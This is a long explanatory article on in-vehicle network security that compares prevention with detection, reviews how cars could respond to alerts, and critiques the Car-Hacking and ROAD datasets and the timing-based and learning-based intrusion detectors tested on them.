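Miller and Valasek leaned towards this approach when they moved from attacking cars to securing them at Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. They advised makers of level 4 cars to separate the car's systems, sign all communications inside the vehicle, and remove unneeded code and connections (eWeek, 2018). They wanted to make hacking the car so hard that attackers would "go and hack something else".

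A company that owns its driverless cars can do more to secure them than a carmaker that sells them. Miller told McLellan's audience that such a company can track every car, update its software in the garage each night, remove the diagnostic port and lock the hood. In the same talk he argued for detection, since a car's network carries less varied traffic than an office network and an attack should stand out. So the cars with no human fallback may be the easiest to defend. They are also the most valuable target, because one remote weakness could let an attacker reach the whole fleet at once, which Miller considered the most worrying kind of attack.

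The distinction between prevention and detection is partly a matter of wording. A control unit that rejects a command because its authentication tag is wrong has detected a forgery, with far less guesswork than a detector that judges whether traffic looks unusual. If newer networks such as CAN XL make tags practical, a car could recognise foreign commands, as the argument requires, without a conventional intrusion detection system. An attacker who stole a key or compromised a legitimate sender would still be able to send commands that the car accepts.

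Limits on the actuators are a weaker substitute. Openpilot caps acceleration at 2 metres per second squared and braking at 3.5, and it limits how quickly the car can leave its path, so that a driver has about a second to react to a wrong steering command before the car crosses a lane line. In the 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues tested such limits with a second set of 1,440 well-timed runs, using larger alterations that Panda might have blocked in a real car. Accidents happened in 792 of those runs, compared with 641 when the commands stayed within the tighter limits. The tighter limits reduced accidents but made the attack harder to notice, as openpilot raised alerts in only four runs with the smaller alterations, compared with 142 with the larger ones.

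A fixed limit can't do much better, because whether a command is dangerous depends on where the car is. Steering gently to the right is correct on a right-hand bend but can cause a crash when there is a guardrail on that side. Zhou and colleagues recommend automated checks just before the actuators carry out a command. To be useful, these checks would have to account for the car's surroundings.

Automatic emergency braking already works this way for the road ahead. In the 2025 study, a brake with an independent sensor prevented every accident caused by wrong distance data, without involving the driver or detecting the attack. A brake that relied on the same corrupted data as openpilot prevented 19% of them. The independent brake also prevented 41% of the accidents caused by steering faults, mainly because a stopped car cannot leave its lane.

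An independent brake might prevent collisions with the car ahead without any need to detect the forged messages, provided that its commands don't cross the bus the intruder controls. Neither study had an equally good safeguard for steering, so the argument for detection is strongest there.

### What the car should do on an alert

Hamad and colleagues describe the dilemma that arises when a working detector raises an alert at motorway speed. The car remains under attack if it keeps using the compromised part, but if it suspends the part until an update arrives, it may lose something it needs to drive.

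They collected 33 possible responses from earlier research on cars and ordinary computer networks. These range from taking no action, to restarting a device or relying on redundant information, to isolating a component or entering a safe mode. The table shows what five options, including two that Miller suggested, would mean for the car.

| Response | If the alert is right | If the alert is wrong |
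|---|---|---|
| Record it and notify the carmaker | The forged commands keep coming | Almost no cost |
| Warn the driver | Helps if a driver is ready and has seconds to spare | A needless scare, and less trust in the next warning |
| Switch off an assistance feature | Helps if the forged commands depend on that feature | The driver has to take over without warning |
| Isolate the suspected unit | Ends the attack if it is the right unit | The car loses a working function |
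| Stop the car | Limits the harm if the brakes still respond | The car is stationary in a traffic lane |

The last row is a hazard by Zhou and colleagues' definition, which includes needless stops because they may cause a rear-end collision. Their simulated driver also caused this kind of hazard. In the 240 acceleration runs with larger alterations, the driver's braking removed the original hazard in 200 and created a new one in 160. A detector that stops the car on a false alert would create the same hazard with no attack to justify it, and the number of such stops would depend on the false alarm rate across all cars on the road.

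So the car needs to weigh the response against the threat. Hamad and colleagues built a prototype, REACT, that tries to do this inside the vehicle. It begins with the HEAVENS method, which scores an attack's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy and adds the scores:

I = S + F + O + P

HEAVENS scores safety and financial impact up to 1,000 but the other two categories only up to 100. Hamad and colleagues score all four on the same scale of 0, 1, 10 or 100, because a car's operation should matter more than money while it is moving. They also add a fifth score for the environment, which can reflect speed, road conditions and nearby objects, and give each score a weight that the system can adjust based on the outcome of a response.

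A hypothetical example shows why the total should include the driving environment. If all scores have equal weight, a forged steering command on a busy motorway might score 100 for safety, 10 for finances, 100 for operation, 0 for privacy and 100 for the environment, a total of 310. At walking pace in an empty car park, the same command might score 1, 1, 100, 0 and 0, a total of 102. Isolating the steering computer could be worthwhile on the motorway but not in the car park.

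REACT took 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response with the slowest algorithm tested. A car at 30 metres per second travels 0.9 metres in that time. The test used embedded hardware and two attack cases, so it shows that a small computer can choose a response fast enough, but not whether the response would be safe in traffic.

REACT also depends on the detector to supply the source, target and result of an intrusion, but a message on a CAN bus doesn't reveal its source. If the detector reports only that the steering traffic looks abnormal, the system can't isolate the right unit, however quickly it picks a response.

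### Who carries out the safe response

Automated cars already have a procedure for ordinary failures. Under the framework that Autocar Pro describes, a car whose driver ignores a request to take over must perform a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. People usually take the resulting "minimal risk condition" to mean a stationary car. Shostack + Friends Blog discusses an industry white paper that widened the term to include degraded operation, such as driving on with reduced abilities. The wider definition suits an attack better, since a car could slow down and leave the motorway instead of stopping in the middle lane.

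Pulling over requires working steering and brakes. After an ordinary failure, the car can rely on its remaining parts to follow commands, but this may not be true after a forgery, because the command to pull over travels on the same bus as the forged ones. To respond safely to a detected attack, the car therefore needs some route to the actuators that the intruder doesn't control, such as a separate line or a steering unit that can hold its course alone.

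Even with a working route, safety mechanisms can interfere with each other. In the 2025 study, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents when the distance and steering were both wrong. Adding emergency braking that could override the driver cut the figure to between 50% and 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the brake's priority over the driver, since the brake handled lane departures worse. That can't be the whole explanation, because a driver combined with a check on command limits, without emergency braking, prevented only 38%.

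The openpilot experiments also tested a neural network that took over whenever the command it computed differed too much from openpilot's. The network had fault-free sensor data, which a car under attack may not have. It prevented nearly all the forward collisions from distance faults but sent many cars out of their lanes instead. Its overall prevention rate was between 23% and 40%, so a replacement controller has to drive well in addition to being free of interference.

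These are control engineering problems, and research on detectors tends not to address them. Most work isolates detection from control or offers only limited, predefined responses, according to *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Forged commands from a genuine sender

The argument is hardest to defend when an intruder controls the computer that is supposed to send the commands. The malicious messages then arrive at the right times, in the right numbers and with the right electrical characteristics. Message authentication doesn't help, because the computer holds the key and will tag a malicious command like any other.

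In the 2022 openpilot scenario, malicious software changes the content of a command that openpilot was going to send anyway, so counting messages would not reveal the attack. *CASAD* (2019) reviewed the evidence available at the time and found that existing techniques could largely catch attacks that disturbed the timing of messages or the physical traits of the sender, but it found no clear evidence that they could catch attacks that did neither.

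van der Ploeg, van de Sluis and colleagues (2023), in *SECREDAS*, describe the same weakness in messages between cars. A car signs what it broadcasts to others, and the signing key sits in tamper-resistant hardware. But if an intruder controls the data on the CAN bus, the communication unit receives false sensor values and puts a perfectly valid signature on them. The receiving car can verify who sent the message, and it is still false.

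The way to catch such a message is to compare its content with something the intruder doesn't control. The SECREDAS project did this between vehicles and roadside equipment at an intersection in Helmond, in the Netherlands. In one scenario, a hijacked car announced that it was stopping for a red light but drove through. Other vehicles could check such announcements against their own sensor data. A single car can similarly compare a steering command with the camera's view of the road, or its actual motion with the motion the planner requested. These checks only work if the camera and the planner can still be trusted. If the intruder has taken over the planner, the requested and actual motion will match, and comparing them won't reveal the attack.

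The project's responses to an alert were cautious. A car that detected an attack on itself could delete its own signing keys so that other cars would stop trusting its messages. If a car was hijacked, the roadside unit warned nearby drivers and requested that the traffic lights switch to red or flashing orange. These measures protect the people around a compromised car but do not change its steering or braking. A human driver remained responsible for safety in every test.

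## The Car-Hacking dataset and its near-perfect scores

A car may have to recognise a forged command within a fraction of a second, so it needs a good detector. Published detectors often score above 99%. Many of them learn from recordings in which the forged messages are already marked. Making such recordings takes a car, expensive equipment and the skill to attack a network safely. Few research groups have all three, so the rest download recordings made by others. According to Koltai and colleagues, the most widely used source seems to be the Car-Hacking dataset, from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab (HCRL) at Korea University.

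### One Sonata, four attacks

Researchers at HCRL connected to a Hyundai YF Sonata through its diagnostic port, injected messages and logged the traffic. Their *car hacking dataset* consists of four recordings with attacks, each 30 to 40 minutes long, and one without. Each attack recording contains 300 bursts of injected messages lasting three to five seconds each, for a total of 15 to 25 minutes, or roughly half the recording.

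The message counts below come from Hoang and Kim (2022), in *Detecting In-vehicle Intrusion via Semi-supervised Learning-based Convolutional Adversarial Autoencoders*.

| Recording | What the researchers injected | Normal messages | Injected messages | Injected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | High-priority messages that crowd out the others | 3,078,250 | 587,521 | 16% |
| Fuzzing | Messages with random identifiers and contents | 3,347,013 | 491,847 | 13% |
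| Gear spoofing | False values for the drive gear | 2,766,522 | 597,252 | 18% |
| RPM spoofing | False values for engine speed | 2,290,185 | 654,897 | 22% |

All four are fabrication attacks, in which the genuine senders keep transmitting as usual. None of them targets the steering or the brakes, the commands that matter most to the argument for detection before automation.

Every message has a label marking it as injected or normal. The labels should be reliable because the people who wrote them also sent the forged messages, and this reliability is a large part of the dataset's appeal. Koltai and colleagues relay two known flaws in the recordings. The Sonata was parked during the attacks but was being driven when the attack-free traffic was recorded. The message times also have long gaps at the end of attack intervals, probably because the parked car went into standby when the injection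 stopped.

### How a network learns from the recordings

A supervised detector learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The best-known one for this dataset comes from the same university as the dataset itself. In *In-vehicle network intrusion detection using deep convolutional neural network*, Song, Woo and Kim (2020) cut down Inception-ResNet, a large image-recognition neural network, to suit CAN traffic.

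They needed an image-like input to use an image network. Their network uses only the message identifiers and ignores the data bytes and timestamps. Hoang and Kim, who used the same input for their own detector, explain how it works. Each identifier becomes a row of 29 bits, the length of the longest CAN identifiers. Stacking 29 consecutive messages gives a square grid of zeros and ones. Most messages repeat at fixed intervals, so the rows of a normal grid follow a familiar order, and an injected message breaks it.

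Hoang and Kim label a grid as an attack if at least one of its 29 messages was injected. About 17% of the messages in the four recordings are injected, but under this rule 38% of the grids are attacks. Waiting for a grid to fill also sets a minimum delay on detection, roughly 14 to 19 milliseconds in the flooding recording, which has between 1,500 and 2,000 messages a second.

A convolutional network slides small filters across the grid. Each filter is a block of adjustable weights that produces a high value wherever the bits under it match a certain pattern. Further layers combine these values to classify the grid as normal or attack. The training program compares this classification with the label, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. This process determines which patterns the filters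 detect, so nobody specifies them by hand.

Hoang and Kim trained on 70% of the grids, used 15% to adjust settings and tested on the remaining 15%. The test grids are new to the network, but they come from the same car and recordings. If the split was random, they also come from the same bursts. The gear recording yields about 218 attack grids per burst, so around 150 of them would be in the training set and the rest in the tuning and test sets.

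The network's scores made it the standard to beat for some years. The 2020 paper reported an F1 of 99.9%. When Hoang and Kim retrained it two years later, they got a precision of 99.98% and a detection rate of 99.84%. In their table, much simpler methods came close on the same grids. A small neural network reached an F1 of 99.8%, a support vector machine 99.7% and a single decision tree 97.7%. On a hard dataset, one would expect a larger gap between a decision tree and the state of the art.

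Other supervised detectors classify each message separately, which is faster. *SecCAN* (2025) describes one inside the chip that connects a control unit to the bus. It uses the identifier and the data bytes, and it must classify the message before the message ends, which leaves at most 37 microseconds on a bus running at one megabit per second. A control unit could then discard a forged message instead of reporting it afterwards.

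Scores in the *SecCAN* comparison table now cluster near 100%. The table lists the 2020 network at 99.95% for flooding and 99.80% for fuzzing. It lists TCAN-IDS at 99.98% for flooding, and for fuzzing at a precision of 99.96%, a detection rate of 99.89% and an F1 of 99.22%. Those three fuzzing figures can't all be right, because F1 always lies between precision and detection rate. The listed precision and detection rate give an F1 of 99.92%, so one digit is probably a misprint. This apparent error of 0.7 percentage points is larger than most of the differences between detectors in the table.

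### Three checks that do as well

*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant, 2026) reports that a rule with little or no learning does about as well, with an F1 above 0.99 on every attack in the dataset. The rule checks whether an identifier is one the car does not normally use, whether one identifier dominates the traffic, and whether a data byte stays constant.

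The scores are high because the attacks are easy to detect. The flood uses an identifier that is absent from the Sonata's normal traffic, so a list of known identifiers is enough to catch it. Fuzzing draws identifiers at random. If a car uses 60 of the 2,048 identifiers that the common 11-bit format allows, about 97% of random identifiers will be unfamiliar, and a group of messages with several random ones will almost certainly include at least one unfamiliar identifier. In the two spoofing recordings, the forged messages contain a constant byte that real signals don't have.

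Hegde and colleagues were testing a detector of their own, which learns only from normal traffic. For each identifier it computes 14 statistics over the most recent messages, such as the gaps between them and the variety of byte values. It then expresses each statistic as a distance from that identifier's own normal average μ, in units of its normal spread σ:

r = (x − μ) / σ

If a message normally arrives every 10 milliseconds with a spread of 0.5 milliseconds, and the gap falls to 5 milliseconds, then r is −10, which is far from normal. The Isolation Forest, a standard algorithm, flags groups of messages whose values lie far from the rest. The table compares this detector with the simple rule and with a reconstruction of the 2020 network from *Supervised Contrastive ResNet and Transfer Learning for the In-vehicle Intrusion Detection System* (2022).

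| Attack | 2020 network, rebuilt in 2022 (F1) | Rule with three checks (F1) | Detector by Hegde and colleagues (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.017 |
| Fuzzing | 0.998 | above 0.99 | 0.473 |
| Gear spoofing | 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.946 |
| RPM spoofing | 0.999 | above 0.99 | 0.992 |

The studies prepared and split the data differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even so, the detector with the most elaborate statistics in the table misses the flooding attack, which a list of known identifiers catches. The flood uses an identifier that has never appeared before, so it has no normal average of its own. The detector falls back on an average over all identifiers, and the flood doesn't stand out against it.

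The 2020 network may not use the same cues as the simple rule. Its input is a grid of identifiers without the data bytes, so it can't use the frozen byte. But strange identifiers and excessive repetition are both plainly visible in that grid, so the network probably learned to use them.

### Tuned to one attack, blind to the others

Hegde and colleagues also tried their detector on attacks other than the one they had tuned it for. The table gives the detection rates.

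| Tuned on | Flooding | Fuzzing | RPM spoofing | Gear spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 1.0% | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fuzzing | 1.0% | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RPM spoofing | 0.0% | 3.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Gear spoofing | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

A detector tuned on RPM spoofing caught nearly all RPM spoofing but no gear spoofing, which is the same kind of attack on a different signal. Even the detector tuned on flooding missed flooding. Hegde and colleagues conclude that the model learns the pattern of one attack, not a general concept of an attack.

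I would expect a smaller collapse from a detector that learns only from normal traffic, and the preprint doesn't explain what training on an attack means for such a detector.

It may mean that each detector took its baseline and alarm threshold from the normal stretches of one recording. If so, the result is worse than a failure to recognise unfamiliar attacks, because a baseline from one recording of the Sonata would have been useless on another.

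Hoang and Kim got a much better result from a similar test. They trained their own detector, which needs labels for only a small part of its data, and withheld the labels for one attack at a time. It still caught 98% of the flooding grids, 84% of the fuzzing grids and over 99% of the grids for each kind of spoofing. Their test was easier because the unlabelled attack was still in the training data. They also suggest that gear and RPM spoofing are so alike that learning one covers the other. That makes sense for a detector that works on identifiers, where both attacks look like one identifier appearing far too often.

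### Shortcuts

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answers in its training data. An invented example shows how this can go unnoticed. Suppose researchers record 1,000 seconds of attacks on a parked car and 9,000 seconds of normal traffic on a drive, during which the car waits at traffic lights for 90 seconds. They train a detector to classify each second as attack or normal, and it learns the simplest rule that works well, which is that a wheel speed of zero means an attack. This rule catches all 1,000 seconds of attack and raises 90 false alarms, for a precision of 92% and an F1 of 0.96. It scores about the same on held-out seconds from the same recordings. On the road, the detector raises an alarm whenever the car stops at a red light and misses every attack on the motorway, because it has learned to detect a stationary car and not forged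 messages.

Car-Hacking has the same mismatch, with attacks recorded while the car was parked and normal traffic recorded while it was being driven. Koltai and colleagues give the stationary car as an example of an artefact a model may rely on. The 2020 network can't have used wheel speed or the gaps in the message times, because it receives neither. A detector could use wheel speed if it reads the data bytes and also trains on the driving recording.

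It's hard to tell which features a large neural network relies on. Tian and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection in Modern In-Vehicle Networks*, consider this opacity a limit on using such detectors in cars. Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues (2026), in the VehicleSec symposium paper *WIP*, avoided this problem by training models that people can read. A decision tree, for example, is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain byte is above 200, that ends in a verdict. Anyone can follow the questions and judge whether they make sense for a car.

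The abstract that accompanies their data, *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), describes how they analysed commonly used datasets, trained decision trees on them, examined the rules the trees learned, and then assessed the models against a realistic attacker. Many of the datasets contained only simple attacks that are easy to tell from normal traffic. The trees tended to learn statistical quirks of the dataset, and their rules had little to do with what the messages mean in a car.

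Lazeski and colleagues call these results preliminary, and "WIP" stands for work in progress. They looked only at detectors that give a yes-or-no result for one message at a time, so their results don't cover detectors that examine sequences, such as the 2020 network. The three-check rule still gives some reason to suspect the same problem there. They propose basing detection on the car's specifications and on engineering knowledge, with machine learning as a tool. This is hard for researchers outside a carmaker because the specifications are mostly secret.

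### How much the dataset can tell apart

Not every detector does well on Car-Hacking. Koltai and colleagues trained three detectors on normal traffic alone and tested them on several datasets, including this one. Two scored an F1 above 98% on Car-Hacking, the dataset their inventors had originally tested them on. The third, which learns the usual sequences of identifiers, scored 69%. Perhaps the sequences it learned while the car was driving didn't fit the parked car, which would have caused false alarms, but that is a guess.

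Their results also show how F1 can flatter a detector on other data. One of the two that had shone on Car-Hacking got an F1 of 80% on an older HCRL dataset from a Kia Soul. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of normal traffic it correctly lets pass, was 50%, no better than a coin toss. A detector that flags everything produces just this pattern. Its detection rate is 1 and its precision equals the share p of attacks in the data, so

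F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.80 when 66% of the data are attacks. On Hoang and Kim's Car-Hacking grids, where 38% are attacks, it would get only 0.55, so scores near 1 there do reflect real detection, though the attacks are easy to detect.

Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025), in *can-sleuth*, ran sixteen machine learning detectors on each of six datasets, after *can-sleuth* (2024) had compared three. They used the standard deviation of the sixteen F1 scores to measure how well each dataset separates detectors, reasoning that a dataset on which every detector scores the same can't help anyone choose between them. The standard deviation was 0.225 for Car-Hacking and 0.239 for the best dataset, the newer can-train-and-test. The difference is small, and Meng is a co-creator of can-train-and-test. Car-Hacking's spread is still wide, which means several of the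 sixteen detectors did badly on it.

Kidmose and colleagues also complain that the two HCRL datasets in their comparison are too small to train a complex model. Can-train-and-test has about ten times as much data. But size can't be the only problem, because complex networks already reach 99.9% on Car-Hacking. A longer recording of the same four attacks on the same parked car would probably not change the scores.

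Lee, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets for Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested detection on more varied attacks. They took the kinds of machine learning detectors that had scored 98% or more on Car-Hacking, then trained and tested them on a 2020 dataset from the same lab, with the same types of attack, and on a dataset with masquerade attacks. On these datasets, F1 scores differed sharply between attack types. They also assessed eight public datasets and found that their creators had mostly injected attacks without regard to how the car normally behaves.

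### What a high score is worth

A detector with a high score on Car-Hacking can pick out crude, high-volume injection from the normal traffic of one car. This is useful because flooding a bus can disable a car's functions, and someone who forges messages without much knowledge of the car is likely to do so conspicuously. Detectors also seem to be best at catching this kind of attack. Across the datasets in Koltai and colleagues' comparison, the strongest of the three detectors averaged an F1 of 94% on floods, while none exceeded 14% on suspension attacks.

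A low score is also informative. Hegde and colleagues' detector scored 0.017 on flooding, which shows that it should be paired with a list of known identifiers, an addition with almost no overhead. Scores above 0.99 are not useful. A score of 99.97% doesn't show that a new detector can do anything the three checks can't, and it is even weaker evidence of how the detector would perform on a different car or against quieter attacks that reuse the car's own identifiers at a modest rate.

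Researchers still use the dataset. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) lists several detectors from 2020 to 2024 that were tested on it. *SecCAN* uses 75,000 messages each from the flooding and fuzzing recordings for its tests. Its main contribution is speed and low energy use, which the ease of the attacks doesn't affect, but its detection scores share the dataset's weakness. The 2026 papers use the dataset more cautiously. Koltai and colleagues include it as one of seven datasets, and Hegde and colleagues treat the simple rule's score as a ceiling and use other data for the real test.

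Verma, Iannacone and colleagues gave this warning in 2020, the year the convolutional network appeared. In *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research*, they wrote that attacks in public data were usually "too easily detectable to truly test the method". They had seen detectors that were said to catch subtle attacks but had been tested only on noisy ones. They used two of their own papers as examples to avoid embarrassing colleagues.

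## The ROAD dataset and detectors based on message timing

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government research centre, recorded the Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer (ROAD) dataset, which contains quieter attacks than those in Car-Hacking. Verma and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 guide to CAN data, which also reviews the six public datasets with labelled attacks that existed at the time.

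In those six datasets, the only real attacks on real cars were fabrications. For subtler attacks, researchers had edited recordings or generated the traffic artificially. Verma and colleagues attribute the shortage of real examples to difficulty and risk. Flooding a bus takes little skill, but forging a meaningful value requires working out how a particular car encodes it, and silencing a genuine sender is harder still. Such experiments can endanger people and permanently disable a control unit. Releasing the data carelessly could also lead the carmaker to sue.

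### A car on rollers

The Oak Ridge researchers drove a mid-2010s passenger car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive at speed while staying in place, and attacked it while its wheels turned. This avoids the mismatch in Car-Hacking between traffic recorded while parked and while moving. The researchers' employer does not allow them to name the car's model.

The 12 normal recordings last about three hours. According to the paper's introduction, all of this driving took place on actual roads, but the paper's list of recordings puts ten on the dynamometer and only two on roads. The drivers sometimes did unusual but harmless things, such as opening a door while the car was moving, so that researchers can check whether a detector mistakes these actions for attacks.

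The 33 attack recordings last about half an hour in total.

| Attack recordings | Number | Effect the researchers saw on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 3 | Accelerator pedal stopped working, lights came on, seats moved |
| False wheel speeds | 3 | Accelerator pedal stopped working, in some cases until a restart |
| False speedometer value | 3 | Speedometer showed its maximum |
| False coolant temperature | 1 | Engine warning light came on |
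| False reversing-light state | 6 | Lights did not match the selected gear |
| Masquerade versions of the 13 false-value recordings | 13 | As in the originals |
| Accelerator attack, with no injected messages | 4 | Car held a fixed speed whatever the pedal position |

In the false-value attacks, the forged messages reuse an identifier that the car already uses and alter only the targeted signal. Checking for unknown identifiers, which is enough to catch the Car-Hacking flood, therefore can't detect them. The attacks inject one forged message for each genuine one, which adds little traffic because most of the targeted identifiers each account for about 4.5% of the messages on the bus.

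Verma and colleagues made the masquerades by copying the 13 recordings and deleting the targeted identifier's genuine messages from the attack period, which left only the forged ones. The remaining messages crossed the bus in that order, and the effect on the car was real. But because no control unit was silenced, the copies can't contain any traces that silencing one would leave on the network. Verma and colleagues knew of no public recording of a real masquerade, although such attacks are possible. They classify Miller and Valasek's later work on the Jeep as one, because the car switched off its collision prevention when it received conflicting messages, so the pair had to silence the genuine sender first.

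The accelerator recordings were made using a vulnerability that the laboratory reported to the carmaker, and they start after the exploit. All the messages in them come from the car's own units, so a detector has to find a mismatch between the speed and the pedal. The laboratory has not published the labels for these recordings, so *CANMentor* (2026), a detector paper that uses ROAD, leaves the recordings out.

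The researchers also replaced the identifiers and scrambled the data fields consistently to hide the car's identity. This preserves the signals but not the order of priority among messages. Koltai and colleagues add that a dynamometer doesn't reproduce the outside conditions of real driving.

### A timing detector, step by step

A timing detector uses the regularity of CAN traffic and ignores what the messages contain. The simplest kind works in four steps:

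1. Record normal traffic and compute the usual interval for each identifier.
2. In live traffic, note when each message arrives and how long the last few took.
3. Compare that time with a threshold, set as a fraction or multiple of the usual interval.
4. Raise an alert when messages arrive too quickly, normally after more than one of them has done so, because a single early message may be harmless.

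Blevins, Moriano and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Based CAN Intrusion Detection Benchmark*, tested a rule of this kind called binning. It raises an alert when the last six messages under one identifier arrived within 3.5 times that identifier's usual message interval. Six messages normally span five intervals, so the rule tolerates some irregularity in timing.

Suppose an identifier normally appears every 10 milliseconds, so six consecutive messages span 50 milliseconds. The alert threshold is 35 milliseconds. Then a forged message begins to arrive 4 milliseconds after each genuine one.

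| Arrival time | Message | Gap since the previous message | Span of the last six messages | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Genuine | 10 ms | 50 ms | No |
| 4 ms | Forged | 4 ms | 44 ms | No |
| 10 ms | Genuine | 6 ms | 40 ms | No |
| 14 ms | Forged | 4 ms | 34 ms | Yes |
| 20 ms | Genuine | 6 ms | 30 ms | Yes |
| 24 ms | Forged | 4 ms | 24 ms | Yes |

The detector raises the alert at the second forged message, 10 milliseconds after the first. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in that time. Blevins and colleagues calculate that the delay for this threshold is at most three usual intervals plus computing time. Here, three intervals last 30 milliseconds, during which the car travels 90 centimetres. For an identifier that appears ten times a second, detection under the same rule could take 300 milliseconds.

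The rule can't identify which message is forged. It also flags the genuine message at 20 milliseconds because it only detects that too many messages have arrived.

### Four timing detectors on ROAD

Blevins and colleagues, most of them from Oak Ridge, compared binning with three other detectors. One flags a message when at least three of the last six gaps between messages were shorter than a set fraction of the average gap. The other two fit a curve to the normal gaps and raise an alert after three improbable gaps in a row. One uses a bell curve, and the other uses a more flexible curve called a kernel density estimate.

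The researchers trained all four on the ten normal dynamometer recordings and tested them on the 16 recordings with real injections. The test recordings contained 1,588,263 messages, of which 61,516 (3.9%) counted as attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all the thresholds tried, and the best F1, which is the score at the most favourable threshold. Random guessing would give an area of about 3.9%.

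| Detector | Area under the curve, all training data | Area under the curve, outliers removed | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning | 87.6% | 82.2% | 99.0% |
| Average gap | 68.9% | 69.1% | 98.6% |
| Bell curve | 0.0% | 9.0% | 26.0% |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.02% | 13.9% | 27.8% |

The two crude rules worked, but the two statistical ones failed, partly because of outliers. One of the attacked identifiers normally repeats every 10 milliseconds, but its longest gap in the training data was almost 180 seconds. A few such pauses raised the standard deviation of the gaps from about 1 millisecond to 352 milliseconds. A gap that is 6 milliseconds too short is easy to detect when the standard deviation is 1 millisecond, but not when it is 352.

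Removing the outliers helped only a little. Blevins and colleagues conclude that the tails of the fitted curves describe the real gaps poorly. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the statistical detectors needed three unusual gaps in a row, while the average-gap detector needed three out of six. Injecting one forged message per genuine one makes short gaps alternate with longer ones, which can make three in a row harder to reach. Both statistical detectors did best at the most lenient threshold tried, so a wider search might have improved them, though probably not to 99%.

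The 99% also needs qualification. Blevins and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the best thresholds by looking at the test attacks, which a carmaker guarding against an unknown attack could not do. The benchmark's count of 61,516 attack messages is also high. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset*, later labelled the same recordings message by message and found 31,803 injected messages, about half as many. The benchmark probably also counted genuine messages under an attacked identifier as attacks, which would explain how a rule that flags genuine and forged messages alike could reach a precision of 98.6%.

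Blevins and colleagues considered the result insufficient, calculating that binning would produce 1,821 false alerts a minute. That figure is too high because they applied the 1.4% error in precision to all messages instead of only the flagged ones. With a detection rate of 99.2%, binning flagged about 61,900 messages, about 870 of them falsely. Over the 12.3 minutes of test data, that is about 70 false alerts a minute, which is still more than any driver would tolerate.

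The team also built binning into a small computer that learns the usual message intervals of the car it is plugged into and lights up when it detects an attack. They demonstrated it on a passenger car during a live injection. Neither the device nor the benchmark deals with messages that have no fixed interval.

### Later results on ROAD

Guerra and colleagues found ROAD much harder than the older data. Their rebuilt version of the 2020 convolutional network, which was near-perfect on Car-Hacking, averaged an F1 of 0.65 on ROAD, even though they trained a separate copy for each type of attack. A recurrent neural network, which is designed for sequences, averaged 0.98 on Car-Hacking and a similar dataset but 0.60 on ROAD when a single model had to recognise every attack. An ensemble of decision-tree models fell to 0.32.

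The recurrent network performed almost perfectly with a separate model for each ROAD attack. Guerra and colleagues doubt that this is practical, since a car would have to run many models at once, each able to detect only the attack it was trained on.

In 2026, Koltai and colleagues tested five detectors on ROAD, and the best was again one that monitors how often each identifier appears. Trained only on normal traffic, it reached an F1 of 96% on one-second blocks of messages. The other four scored between 16% and 68%, and two of them were neural networks that, like CANShield, model the signals inside messages. The second-best detector's F1 of 68% overstates its performance, because its balanced accuracy was only 58%.

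This agrees with the 2021 benchmark. Few clues work better than message frequency when an attacker adds messages. However, across all the datasets in the 2026 comparison, the winning detector averaged an F1 of 90% on injections aimed at one identifier but only 34% on attacks that manipulated a signal's value.

### Why timing fails against masquerade

In the worked example, removing the genuine messages at 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds leaves the forged ones at 4, 14 and 24. These are 10 milliseconds apart, which is the normal interval. The only irregularity is a single gap of 14 milliseconds where the forged messages take over. Six messages now span 50 milliseconds or slightly more, far above the threshold of 35, so the detector raises no alert.

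A stricter rule that reacted to one late message would not help much, because normal messages can also be late. In ROAD's normal traffic, messages with one identifier were usually sent every 10 milliseconds but were sometimes up to 19 milliseconds apart, even after Blevins and colleagues had removed the outliers. They left masquerade attacks out of their benchmark because these do not alter the timing.

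Some of Guerra and colleagues' scores look odd. The 2020 network receives only the order of the identifiers, which a masquerade should leave almost unchanged. Yet a version that examined every run of 29 messages had an F1 of at least 0.94 on four of the five masquerade types, and a second detector that also uses only identifiers did equally well on the same four. Perhaps the forged messages sit slightly out of place in the sequence, since each originally followed a genuine message that the editing removed. Guerra and colleagues also multiplied the rare attack messages in their training data, which could have created other patterns. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that these detectors would catch a real masquerade.

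When timing gives no clue, the most obvious remaining one is the values in the messages. In *Phantom of the Masquerade*, Ameen, Moriano and Ahmed (2026) describe a detector that uses these values and test it on all 13 ROAD masquerades. The detector cuts the traffic into windows of 50 to 400 messages and turns each window into a graph. The points in the graph are identifiers, and arrows show which identifier followed which. Each point also carries the average and spread of its signals. A graph neural network, which combines information from connected points, then classifies the window as normal or attack.

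The score in the table is the probability that the detector ranks a random attack window above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Each score is an average over 36 window settings.

| Forged signal | Messages per second | Size of the change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speeds | 100 | Large | 0.999 |
| Speedometer | 100 | Large | 0.988 |
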